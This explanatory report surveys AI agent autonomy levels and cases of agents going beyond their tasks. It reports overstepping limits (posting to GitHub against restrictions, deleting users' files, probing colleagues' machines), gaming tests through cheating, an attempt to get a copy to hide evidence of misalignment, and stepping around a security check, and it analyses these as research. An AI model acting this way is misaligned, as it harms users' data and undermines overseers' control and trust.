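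Heavy users often run several agents at once. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use Codex, the median OpenAI employee had turns running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of turns a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. One person can't closely watch that much work, even if each run is short.

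Zafin, which makes software for banks, studied an agent platform it had built for its own use. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 requests for changes to two of its products. People stepped in to steer, clarify or correct the work an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two. A product manager described each desired outcome, and people could review the work at intake, after the plan was made and when the result was ready. The order of the steps was fixed, but the agent chose its own approach within each step.

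All the authors work for Zafin, and the claimed 53 per cent saving in effort is based on the developers' own estimates, with no control group. The count of interventions is probably more reliable, but it comes from one company with strict rules.

### Five levels of autonomy

Usage records exist only for products whose makers collect and share them. A broader comparison needs a scale that works from a product's design. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

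- At level 1, the user is an operator who plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- At level 2, the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and acts but asks for advice and preferences along the way.
- At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action.
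- At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of independence as a design choice, separate from its ability. A developer could build an agent at each of the five levels with the same model and tools. They illustrate this with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user searches for reports and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent returns a finished report with its own data analysis.

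Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even a level 5 agent receives its objective from a user. The user can be another AI system. A subagent that works without further input is at level 5 in relation to its lead agent, even if a person closely supervises the lead agent.

The levels are also hard to apply. In a pilot questionnaire for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), developers found options based on the levels difficult and slow to interpret. The final survey instead used a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

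### Thirty products compared

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to 30 widely used products and sorts them into three groups.

| Type of product | Number | Usual level | Typical arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | The agent acts, then waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | The agent carries out a web task with little chance to intervene |
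| Enterprise agents | 13 | 1 to 2 in design, often 3 to 5 once running | A person sets up the agent, then events start it |

A single product can cover a wide range of independence levels. An ordinary chat may be at level 1, while a "deep research" request in the same window may be anywhere from level 3 to level 5. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but a customer can let them run in the background without it.

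Enterprise agents make the biggest jump because, as in the ServiceNow example, people make the decisions beforehand. A level 5 enterprise agent may have a much narrower objective than a level 1 assistant discussing business strategy. Browser agents similarly reach the highest levels on tasks that end within minutes, such as filling in a form or booking a table.

One condition for entering the Index shows how easy it is to confuse independence with open-ended aims. A product must be able to pursue high-level objectives, for which Staufer and colleagues give the example "make money". In practice, a product meets this condition if it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general description of a task. A travel assistant that searches for flights, compares them and fills in a booking form would qualify, even though its only aim is to arrange the trip.

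Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, demonstrations and companies' replies, and didn't test how the agents behave. They also included only products at level 2 or above, so the Index can't show how independent a typical AI product is. It describes the market at the end of 2025. For the risk argument, its findings on whether agents can be stopped may matter as much as the levels. Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent, while four that act autonomously document neither.

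### Caution or a lasting preference?

Anthropic concludes that people allow models less autonomy than the models could handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes.

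Many turns are short because the user wants a quick answer, not because anything limits the agent. Someone who asks what a piece of code does wants an answer in seconds, and questions about existing code were the most common specific type of request in *SWE-chat*. Cost also plays a part. Only 9 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that prices and usage limits had no effect on how they used agents.

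The longest turns grew smoothly and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that users were changing their habits. This is better evidence for an overhang, meaning that agents could handle more independence than users give them. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

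Feng and colleagues propose a test that could measure the gap directly. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more human involvement in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. If an agent succeeds at level 5 but its maker sells it at level 3, the maker has designed it to operate two levels below the autonomy it can handle.

If the gap comes from caution, it should shrink as models become more reliable and people get used to them. The rise in automatic approval fits this explanation, and so does the concern about reliability among the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed.

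Approval may also be weakening as a check without anyone deciding to give it up. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions this way. Each of these approvals would still appear in records as human control.

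Other answers are more consistent with a lasting preference. Of developers who chose to work without an agent, 51 per cent said they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and a better model wouldn't remove that reason. Only 34 per cent of developers gave agents high autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53 per cent in testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 per cent. Personal habits therefore seem to matter more than the type of work, though 70 per cent of the variation remains unexplained and the sample wasn't representative.

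The same programmer may also want strict oversight of some files or actions and much lighter oversight of others. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, reports this from its own survey.

Caution seems to explain why people approve individual steps, since they do so less as they gain experience or tire of reading requests. Choosing what to work on seems to be more a matter of lasting preference. Even in the quarter of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads", a person supplies the prompt. The evidence for a lasting preference is weaker, however, because people's 70 per cent share of planning decisions is an average over seven months and doesn't show whether that share is falling. If it falls as models improve, people kept control of the objective partly out of caution too.

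Developers may see control and autonomy as compatible. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. For example, a shop manager who can undo any change an agent makes to the checkout has less reason to approve each one, and she might let the agent work all night as long as it stays within the job she gave it.

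## When agents go beyond the task they were given

An agent that works all night may go beyond its task. The objective set by its instructions (its assigned objective) can differ from the objective that best explains what it does (its pursued objective). Suppose the manager of the bicycle shop asks for a checkout that loads in under two seconds, and the agent changes the speed test so that any page passes. The assigned objective is a fast checkout, but the pursued objective is a passing test.

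Technical documents describe only the objective an agent is assigned. The manual for a goal command explains who states the goal and who may end it, but not what the agent will do if the goal proves hard. Finding that out requires watching agents at work, but not a theory of what goes on inside them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that treating a complex system as a rational agent with goals can give useful predictions. They make no claims about the models' inner states.

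### Reasons to overreach on a task that ends

Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips to make keeps using resources to become more certain of the count. The same reasoning applies to access. Suppose the checkout agent has a 60 per cent chance of reaching two seconds with its current permissions, and a 90 per cent chance if it can also change the live database. The extra access then adds 30 percentage points to its chance of success, even though the task has an end. In general, let *p* be the chance of success now, *p′* the chance with some extra access or resource, and *c* whatever the agent loses by getting it, measured on the same scale. An agent that maximises its chance of success has a reason to get the extra whenever

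*p′* − *p* > *c*

This condition doesn't require an open-ended goal. The usual reply is that a bounded task gives weaker reasons, and that they end with the task. The gain can't exceed 1 − *p*, and this limit shrinks as the agent approaches success. Once the checkout passes its test, access to the database adds nothing. An agent told to raise profit would still have a use for that access next week, and might also want things that take longer to become useful, such as influence over the shop's budget.

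The reply is right about what happens after the task, but less reassuring about what happens during it. The possible gain from breaking a rule is largest when the agent is stuck and *p* is close to zero, because a forbidden method may then offer the only chance of success. Only *c* then holds the agent back, and *c* depends on how heavily the agent's training makes it weigh a broken rule. The damage can also outlast the task, for example if the agent permanently deletes a database.

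A subagent can overdo a narrow role in the same way. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts only answers beyond doubt and so delays the task it is meant to help finish. The verifier resembles the paperclip counter, though the system as a whole only has to answer a question.

When an agent goes beyond its task, it may have an open-ended goal of its own, it may be pursuing a bounded task too zealously, or someone may have specified the task badly. These explanations lead to different predictions.

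| What to observe | Open-ended goal of its own | Overzealous pursuit of a bounded task | Poor specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the task is finished | The agent keeps gathering access or resources | It stops | It stops, if the instructions make clear what finished means |
| When the instructions become clearer | Little changes | It may still overstep when stuck | Most of the overstepping disappears |
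| Across unrelated tasks | The same aim recurs | The aim changes with the task | The behaviour follows the wording |

### Cheating on a test

In June, METR (2026) got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of human task that the model completes half the time. They depend on how METR treated cheating:

- If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
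- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows. The first figure measures how well the model achieved the objective it was assigned. If the model was pursuing a high score instead, the last figure is closer to a measure of how well it achieved that, and it is more than 20 times as large as the first.

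Poor specification probably explains part of this, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But it can't easily explain cases where the task ruled out the strategy. Running the same tasks with and without an explicit warning against cheating would help show how much of the behaviour depends on wording.

METR also mentions incidents inside OpenAI in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This is more worrying than a stolen answer because concealment would help with almost any goal, though that includes merely finishing the current task without interruption. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, and thinks the company would probably also have noticed systematic power-seeking. It adds that a future model with a much cleaner record could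 be a greater concern, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents given the bounded task of solving cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

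### A public post and some deleted files

Agents have also gone beyond their task when there was no score to raise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the benchmark's instructions ask participants to submit results on the public site GitHub, and the model did so despite restrictions meant to prevent outside access.

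The conflict between the two sets of instructions explains why the model considered GitHub, but not why it kept trying for an hour when earlier models, under the same restrictions, gave up on that part of the task. The word "only" also made the instruction almost unambiguous. So the case involves both a specification problem and overeagerness, and the overeagerness caused most of the harm. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but six later record-setting entries cite it.

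In another incident, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. After a security check blocked its first attempt, the model stated openly that its next steps were meant to avoid the check, so it knew and understood the limit. It still kept to the problem it had been working on, as one would expect when a model pursues a bounded task too hard.

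Forgetting seems to explain other cases. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. After pausing access to the model, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews entire runs, then restored access to a limited group. When it replayed earlier incidents with the new safeguards, they missed only actions it judged low-severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, then explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI could find no good reason for this. This incident fits least well with the idea that everything an agent does serves its task, though looking for a missing resource is quite different from accumulating resources.

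The file deletions that users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported in July 2026 look more like accidents. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish said the model completed his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. A subagent received a wrong or incomplete file path and began deleting files from his home directory. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a similar report from the investor Matt Shumer, who lost most of the files in his home directory when a subagent made a mistake during a cleanup.

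Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who called the deletions an "honest mistake" in which the model confuses a temporary folder with the user's home directory. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users gave the agent full access without protections. The mix-up would explain why the agent deleted the wrong folder, but not why it started a cleanup nobody had asked for. If Kudish's account is right, starting the cleanup was overreach, and it happened after the task had ended. However, the cleanup gave the agent nothing it could use later.

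OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI says its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is better at staying within its authorised scope.

### Losing the goal over a long run

An agent can also depart from its objective gradually, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI as managers of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions assign it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. News reports and emails from investors then argue for profit, but never directly tell it to change its goal. The score compares how much of its budget the agent puts into suitable shares with and without this pressure:

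drift = (share of budget without pressure) − (share of budget under pressure)

If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies in a quiet run and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. Scores below zero count as zero.

All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal of maximising profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly, so much of the drift came from instructions that didn't state priorities clearly.

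A second experiment is closer to Bostrom's concern. The agent's real goal is to cut emissions, but it must first make money until the fund reaches a set size. If the agent kept seeking profit after that, it would be treating a means as an end. Arike and colleagues call this "intrinsification" and treat their experiment as a search for early signs of it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it was sometimes slow to sell its old shares.

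The agents probably drifted because they tend to continue whatever pattern their context contains, not because they had developed a desire for money. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's own messages from the first phase with random strings, and the agent drifted more when it had more of them in its context. Filling the same space with one repeated token had much less effect in most cases. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

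At the end of most runs in the hardest setting, GPT-4o mini also named a goal other than the one it was assigned. Its goal may have changed, but it may instead have inferred that goal from the trades in its record.

Agents can also drift towards values such as security, rather than money or power. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow while comments in the code argued against it. When the rule favoured speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but was breaking it every time by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security, it drifted much less. Two of the three models moved mainly towards security or privacy, which they had probably learned to value in training. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy under pressure. The projects were small and the choices rather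 artificial, but the results suggest that an agent can abandon an instruction to be more careful.

### Drift that passes from one agent to another

Newer models resist this pressure better when they work alone. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with models from 2025 and the older GPT-4o mini. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the models except GPT-4o mini stayed on their assigned goal for 30 rounds. The researchers then let each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode on, usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently throughout the investment tests.

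After taking over from a run with a temporary goal, many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. This matters for the risk argument because the models were leaving earlier decisions in place more than they were pursuing a rival goal. Clearer instructions helped some models, and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently once told that the budget included shares it already held.

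The effect varies with the setting. In a simulated emergency department, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a portfolio. The ranking of models is tentative because they used few runs, and the takeover test under pressure relied on a single drifting run from GPT-4o mini.

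*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) describes a similar problem in subagents that inherit a lead agent's whole conversation. They can act on a conclusion the lead agent has since abandoned, even when the correct evidence is also in their context. In the paper's experiments, some of the smaller models performed worse when they inherited the full context. A fresh context avoids old errors, but it can leave out limits that the user set.

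In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such limits disappear. They divide a user's request into the work to do and its boundary, which includes actions that need the user's approval. In one task, the agents have to check payments to suppliers and prepare a batch, but may not issue any payment, although they have the tools to do so throughout. No attacker interferes, and no message argues for breaking the rule.

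Across 600 such office tasks and five models, single agents took an unauthorised action in 0.4 per cent of tasks and networks of equal agents in 0.7 per cent. Hierarchies, in which supervisors delegate to workers, did so in 11.7 per cent. They also completed 97.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 86.1 per cent for the networks. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7 per cent with one layer of supervision and 19.8 per cent with three, but deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so the number of layers may not be the cause.

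More than seven in ten of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task, though the goal usually survived. GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the limit in 44.7 per cent of tasks, but hierarchies made up entirely of Sol took unauthorised actions in only 1.0 per cent. When Sol was in charge of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the rate was 24.9 per cent. Teams made up entirely of Nano averaged about 9 per cent, so the mixed team did worse than teams of either model alone, which testing each model separately wouldn't have predicted.

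Xu and colleagues reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models by adding a separate component that compares each proposed action with the user's original request, whatever the lead agent wrote in its brief. This lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a list of permissions down the chain worked badly, because the agents tightened it until necessary work became impossible, lowering completion by up to 36.3 points. These were simulated office tasks with explicit limits, so the results may not carry over to coding or to unstated expectations.

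### Open-ended goals, excess zeal or poor instructions?

No single explanation covers all these cases, partly because researchers have no agreed way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation, which *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies as an open problem. An agent that changes its plan after getting new information may be doing what its user would want.

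*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) distinguishes between agents that broaden their scope beyond what someone delegated to them, agents that replace the original goal with another, and agents that pursue a hidden side-task along with the original goal. Most of the incidents belong in the first category. The model that posted to GitHub was still trying to finish its benchmark entry, and the supervisors and workers in *MasDrift* were still preparing payments. Some of the drifting investment agents arguably belong in the second, although they replaced the original goal mostly with a continuation of their earlier behaviour.

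Overzealous pursuit of a bounded task best explains the incidents at OpenAI and the cheating that METR found. The agents pushed hardest where they were stuck, and what they sought was usually closely connected to the task. Poor specification made several cases worse, but clearer instructions alone wouldn't fix the problem. In *MasDrift*, users set explicit limits, but the lead agents still failed to pass them on. Xu and colleagues also report that OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's overstepping to eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

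Many cases are simpler failures. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In the first, the intention is no longer in the agent's context. In the second, the agent loses the link between a goal and the object it concerns. The lost limits in *MasDrift* resemble the first kind. The deletions resemble the second, since the agent had a folder to delete and picked the wrong one.

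None of this evidence shows an agent with an open-ended goal of its own, but most of it comes from agents that were still working on a task, when an overzealous agent and one with goals beyond the task would behave most alike. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment.

A tendency to seek high scores may recur in every task, especially if training rewarded it. It would be an open-ended goal only if the agent used one task to prepare for the next, for example by keeping access that would help it score well later. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of misbehaviour to establish whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. A simpler experiment would be to give an agent more time and access than its task requires and see whether it uses the excess after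 finishing. Developers can withdraw that access at the end of a task without waiting for the result, since doing so wouldn't hinder an agent with no further aims.
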